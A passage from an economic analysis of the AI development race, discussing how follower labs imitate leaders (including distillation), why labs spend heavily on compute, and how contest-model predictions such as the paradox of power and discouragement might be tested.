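The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If leading models improve twice as fast as before, a developer three months behind is missing twice as much progress. Under the difference form, its share of the prize could then shrink even though it is still three months behind.

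### Imitation as cheap effort

A follower can keep up while spending less because it does not have to repeat everything the leader did. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to improve a model, each costing 10 to test, and only one works. The leader may spend 100 to find it, while a follower that learns which one worked spends 10. In a contest model, this means the follower's spending has more impact per dollar.

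Imitators can learn from leaders by reading published research, hiring people who worked on the leading models, or observing that a new ability is possible. They can also use *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. The answers replace some of the expensive data and trial and error that the stronger model required. Followers also make progress without copying. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes that model's success to scaling up known methods, data and tools, which takes skill and computing power.

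Lower costs may let followers charge less. Willison, a software developer, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5 and scores 55 on an index, compared with 58 for Opus. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, since a company may sell at a loss to win customers. Competition from cheaper models shortens the time in which the leader can profit from its work. If a new model earns an extra 30 a month until others match it, a six-month lead is worth 180 and a three-month lead only 90. A leader that spent 100 to develop the model would make money with the six-month lead but lose money with the three-month lead.

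Copying brings a follower closer to the leader but not past it. To overtake, the follower has to make its own discoveries, at a cost closer to the leader's. A simple contest model leaves out this limit, so it overstates what imitation can do. In the model, imitation can make the follower the favourite and reduce spending on both sides, as other differences in skill do.

The same limit affects the case for a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower continues at full speed while the leader waits. A follower that relies on copying would slow down as it ran out of things to copy, so the leader could pause for longer before losing its lead. This argument depends heavily on how much of the followers' progress relies on the leaders', and nobody has measured that.

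### Other reasons for high spending

Heavy spending by a small lab fits the paradox of power but can have other causes. The lab may be spending investors' money, whereas a party in Hirshleifer's model has only its own resources to divide. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised 141 billion dollars and still held about 131 billion of it. Its spending is high relative to its revenue, but its computing expense of 8.9 billion in half a year is only about 7 percent of the money it holds. Investors can also provide more money if a lab does well, so its resources depend partly on its position in the race.

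Companies also build data centres because they expect to sell the output. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes high demand alongside enormous spending. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40 percent in each of the next two years. Even a monopolist would invest heavily if it expected such growth. A fast-growing firm also spends heavily relative to its current revenue because it is building for future customers.

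Finally, company totals for capital spending combine the cost of serving customers, which is production, with the cost of research, which is closer to contest effort, though much of it is also useful. The same computers can serve customers in the daytime and train new models at night. Meta describes its new Muse as very expensive to run, so some of its spending goes to serving users rather than to getting ahead.

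Computers also keep some of their value when their owner falls behind. SpaceX, an affiliate of the rival lab xAI, has agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre for 1.25 billion dollars a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus. A developer that rents its computers to a competitor may be putting less effort into the race even while its capital spending stays high, so discouragement could appear as renting long before any developer quits.

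### Telling the predictions apart

A single year's ratio of spending to revenue can fit more than one prediction. A more informative test is how the same developer changes the computing power it uses for research, excluding what it uses for customers, when either its money or its position in the race changes.

| What changes | Paradox of power | Discouragement | Very large prize |
|---|---|---|---|
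| The developer gets more money, and its position stays the same | It spends a smaller fraction of the new total | The amount depends mainly on the gap | It spends all the new money |
| It falls further behind, and its money stays the same | Little change | It cuts its research | No change, since it already spends everything |

Under the paradox of power, the share of extra money that a developer spends on effort depends on the model. The developer spends none of it when both sides can already afford to contest a fixed outside prize fully, and a quarter in the common-pool model with m = 1.

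Anthropic's unspent $131 billion seems to rule out the simplest version of the large-prize explanation, in which a developer immediately spends everything it has. It does not rule out a version in which the company spends as fast as suppliers can deliver, since its commitments are several times its cash. A share sale would provide a useful test if the company reports its research computing before and after the sale, and if chips are available to buy. A better test would be a case where a developer loses ground to a rival's sudden advance while its funding and expected sales stay the same. If the developer then cuts its research computing, discouragement is the best of the explanations.
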